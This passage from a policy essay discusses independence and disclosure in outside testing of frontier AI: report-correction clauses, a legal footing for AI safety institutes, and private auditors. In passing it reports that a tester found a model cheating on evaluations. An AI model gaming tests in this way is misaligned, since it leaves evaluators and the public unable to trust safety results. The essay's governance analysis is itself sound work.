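*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends something close to this for private auditors. Companies would get a structured chance to correct factual errors, but no undue influence over the conclusions. The paper contrasts this with current practice, in which outside assessors usually work under individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. If companies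 could only correct factual errors, a communications team would have no reason to be involved.

Such a clause could be modelled on the EU's rules. A company would have 21 days to respond to the findings, as it does before the EU imposes a fine, and would have to justify each claim of confidentiality for the claim to stand.

The most obvious objection is that a developer might refuse to sign, or sign and then provide less. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept working with the UK institute after unflattering reports, so the risk may be fairly small with them, but other developers could behave differently. Companies could also define "error" too broadly. OpenAI suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating might reflect better instruction-following, and it could have called METR's report mistaken for leaving this out. Printing the company's interpretation next to the tester's would be better than negotiating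 over a single text.

Unfixed flaws are harder to handle, because a set deadline for publication could force a tester to reveal a jailbreak while it still worked. The agreement could let the tester withhold the method for longer but still publish that the flaw exists, although even this would help attackers work out where to look.

### A legal footing for the institutes

Some reformers want to establish the institutes by statute, because a contract with a developer cannot stop a minister from blocking a report. The British government promised to do this in its January 2025 reply to Parliament, and the bill before Congress would do it for the US centre. A statute could give a testing body a director whom ministers cannot easily remove, a duty to publish its reports, and a short list of permitted reasons for delay.

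Legislators could just as easily write more secrecy into the law, though, and a law designed around today's models might not suit later ones. Independence could also reduce the influence an institute gets from being close to ministers.

If the law also guaranteed access, developers might treat the institute as a regulator and become more guarded. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) lists coordination with regulators and information sharing among the questions and trade-offs raised at an expert workshop. One possible solution is to separate investigation from enforcement, as many countries do for air accidents. Investigators publish what happened and why, while other bodies decide who should pay or go to court. An AI developer would still worry that a regulator could read the published report and start a case, but its engineers would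 not be talking directly to the people who set the fine.

### Independent auditors

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, to verify developers' claims about safety and security. They don't think everything should be public, because many important details are confidential for good reasons and outsiders would need expert help to understand them. The auditors would see confidential material, but only some of the team would see the most sensitive parts, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, and everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version.

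They also want each report to state how much confidence it deserves, using one of four proposed levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but nobody knows how to do that yet. Such a label would have been useful in OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 announcements about their work with government testers.

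Independence is harder to guarantee, because the developer being audited would often pay the auditor. The recommendations include:

- public disclosure of financial ties;
- standard terms, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor;
- waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction;
- new ways of paying for audits that make auditors less dependent on the company;
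- a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

Congress created that American body in 2002, after Enron's accountants, whom the company paid very well, had approved its misleading accounts. The episode is a good argument for the safeguards, but it also gives reason to doubt the whole idea, because a developer that dislikes an auditor's conclusions could hire another one the next year, even with standard terms. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, which might benefit from a market in audits.

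With a redacted summary, readers again have to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence. The summary would be more useful if the auditor chose the redactions. Brundage and colleagues would let both auditors and companies publish redacted summaries, but in their summary of the proposal they do not specify who would make the final decision on what to redact.

The AI Office's rules for outside experts are milder on independence. The Commission has to consider an expert's contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months, along with any shared ownership, management or staff, and experts must declare their interests. A developer can object to an expert it considers unsuitable. The rules do not set a waiting period before an expert can take a job with the developer afterwards, although Brundage and colleagues recommend one. But few people outside the companies can evaluate a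 frontier model well, and some of them might turn down a short appointment if a waiting period kept them out of the industry for a year.
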